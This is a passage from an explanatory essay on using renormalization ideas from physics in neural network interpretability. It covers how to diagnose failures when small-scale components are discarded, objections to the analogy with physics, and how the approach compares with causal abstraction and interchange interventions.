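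The order of the steps allows another explanation, because only a model that loses directions before fine-tuning has a chance to compensate during it. Briefly retraining the model that loses them afterwards would help separate the two explanations. The warning about alignment is also an extrapolation, since the experiment measured only question answering. Under either explanation, though, directions that seemed disposable before fine-tuning may be necessary afterwards, so anyone choosing a cutoff has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

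In small image classifiers, Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest 20 per cent of singular values hardly affected a normally trained network but clearly harmed one whose weights had stayed close to their random starting values. The cleanest kernel theories describe the second kind of network. This is a reason to test truncation by kernel eigenvalue, but it doesn't refute it, because kernel eigenvalues and singular values give different rankings.

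### Diagnosing a failure

Greenspan and colleagues list four possible reasons why discarding small-scale components might damage a measurement:

- the scale axis does not follow the network's own hierarchy;
- the cutoff is at the wrong resolution;
- the measure of relevance does not match the level of detail that the computation needs;
- one of the discarded features is dangerously irrelevant.

Distinguishing these requires further experiments. If keeping more components in the same order corrects the measurement, the cutoff was probably too coarse. If another ordering works with the same number of components, the axis or the measure of relevance was wrong. The Pythia result suggests the ordering was the problem, since a middle group was safer to remove than the smallest one. A dangerously irrelevant feature is harder to diagnose because the description may work on nearly every input and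 fail only under particular conditions.

According to the agenda, some failures may have no remedy. Guarantees that hold in idealised cases may weaken in real systems, and the tools may need too much compute to run on the largest models. The agenda is a proposal without experiments of its own, so it gives a way to classify failures but no evidence about how common each kind is.

### Objections to the analogy

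Physicists can often bound the effect of distant details because interactions weaken with distance. In the Ising chain at K = 1, two spins 20 sites apart have a correlation of only 0.004. Attention links distant tokens directly and has no comparable limit, which a sceptical commenter on the 2025 roadmap raised as a difficulty. Greenspan agreed that a theory of the network's representations would be non-local in the input tokens. He replied, however, that long-range dependencies only change the kind of renormalization one needs, and that much depends on how one measures locality.

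The agenda supports this reply with the critical Ising model, which physicists can also describe with variables other than spins. A smoothing step that is local in those variables becomes non-local when translated back into spins, but the large-scale behaviour is the same. Attention might similarly be short-range in some variable other than token position, such as a kernel-based distance, so non-locality in tokens does not rule out the approach in principle. But physicists know the other variables for the Ising model, whereas the agenda only suggests candidates for a language model. It also warns that a poor choice could produce a coarse description that is cryptic and highly non-local.

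Networks also lack a rule for rescaling. This makes their scaling exponents ambiguous, but it matters less for separation of scales, because the tolerance ε is in the units of the measurement, such as logits or percentage points, and one can test it without deciding how much "longer" a coarse feature is than a fine one.

There is also no fundamental reason for networks to have fixed points, as the agenda admits. It expects that coarse-graining a network indefinitely would leave only noise, so it stops at the scale of the behaviour one wants to measure. Commenting on the roadmap, the sceptic also questioned the emphasis on phase transitions, because there are many of them and much interesting physics happens far from them. Greenspan replied that the interesting ones are still worth classifying, such as the change from memorising to generalising, and that fixed points are useful reference points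 even for systems not near one.

This is a fair defence of studying fixed points, but it doesn't provide the benefit physicists get from them. Without a shared fixed point, there is no universality to justify applying a result from one network to another. Greenspan and colleagues suggest a more modest requirement, that small changes in data, initialisation or architecture should not drastically alter the effective features and their order of relevance. Researchers could test this directly, and it would be useful even if no fixed point exists.

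Networks also have a much narrower range of scales over which irrelevant interactions can fade. A centimetre of iron is tens of millions of atoms long, so an interaction with an exponent of −1 becomes tens of millions of times weaker between the atomic scale and the centimetre scale. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues differ in size by a factor of 128. If dictionary size corresponded to length, an interaction with the same exponent would keep nearly 1 per cent of its strength, which might be too much to ignore under a strict tolerance.

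The remaining objection is that a network has many incompatible coarse-grainings. Separately trained dictionaries can differ, and so can groupings by direction, firing or effect on the output. The agenda argues that physicists also have many schemes, which often lead to the same large-scale theory. But the roadmap noted that in some physical systems only one of several schemes gives meaningful predictions.

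Another commenter on the roadmap saw a security problem in having several valid schemes. If a network had six stable coarse-grainings and we checked only one, we could miss information hidden in the other five. The commenter suggested checking several of them. Greenspan thought this might help but doubted that anyone could list every possible scheme.

Two coarse descriptions with incompatible features can still give compatible predictions of the same measurement. If each predicts a logit to within 0.1 on every input, their predictions can differ by at most 0.2, even if they share no features. This bound applies only to that logit, so either description could still omit information that affects other measurements. The bound also does not determine which description is the better explanation.

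### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is an alternative that needs no notion of scale. A researcher proposes a simple causal model of what the network computes and matches each of the model's variables to some part of the network. As *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the match is exact if changing the network and then translating the result into the simple model's variables always gives the same result as translating the change first and then applying it to the simple model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents this approach as a foundation for interpretability and describes many existing methods in its terms, including sparse autoencoders.

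Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6, and copy that group's activations from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes grading an imperfect match between the network and the simple model by the proportion of these interventions that have the same effect in both.

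The exact condition can include separation of scales. Changing only the discarded part should correspond to no change in the simple model. If the permitted interventions include all such changes, exact agreement means that none of them can affect the measurement, so ε is zero. An ordinary interchange test covers far fewer of these changes, because it varies the discarded part only in the ways that the chosen inputs happen to differ.

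The graded score is also an average. If one intervention in a million fails, the score is 0.999999, and a test of 10,000 random interventions has a 1 per cent chance of finding a failure. Causal abstraction therefore has the same difficulty with rare features as mean attribution, unless the researcher searches for failures or proves that none exist.

Greenspan and colleagues argue that renormalization would add a scale, a flow between abstractions, and quantitative bounds on when the separation holds. Some of these additions are more distinctive than others. One could require an error bound in causal abstraction without any physics. Causal models can also form a hierarchy, since applying two exact translations in succession gives another exact translation, provided that the second covers every intervention the first produces.

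The more distinctive addition would be a rule like K′ = R(K), which calculates the next coarse description from the current one. In causal abstraction, the researcher must propose and test each simple model. With a known rule and exponents, researchers could also predict how quickly the influence of discarded details fades at unmeasured scales. Peraza Coppola and colleagues have such a rule for networks close to the extremely wide limit. No one has yet supplied one for the features of a trained language model, where interventions remain the more practical way to check a coarse description.
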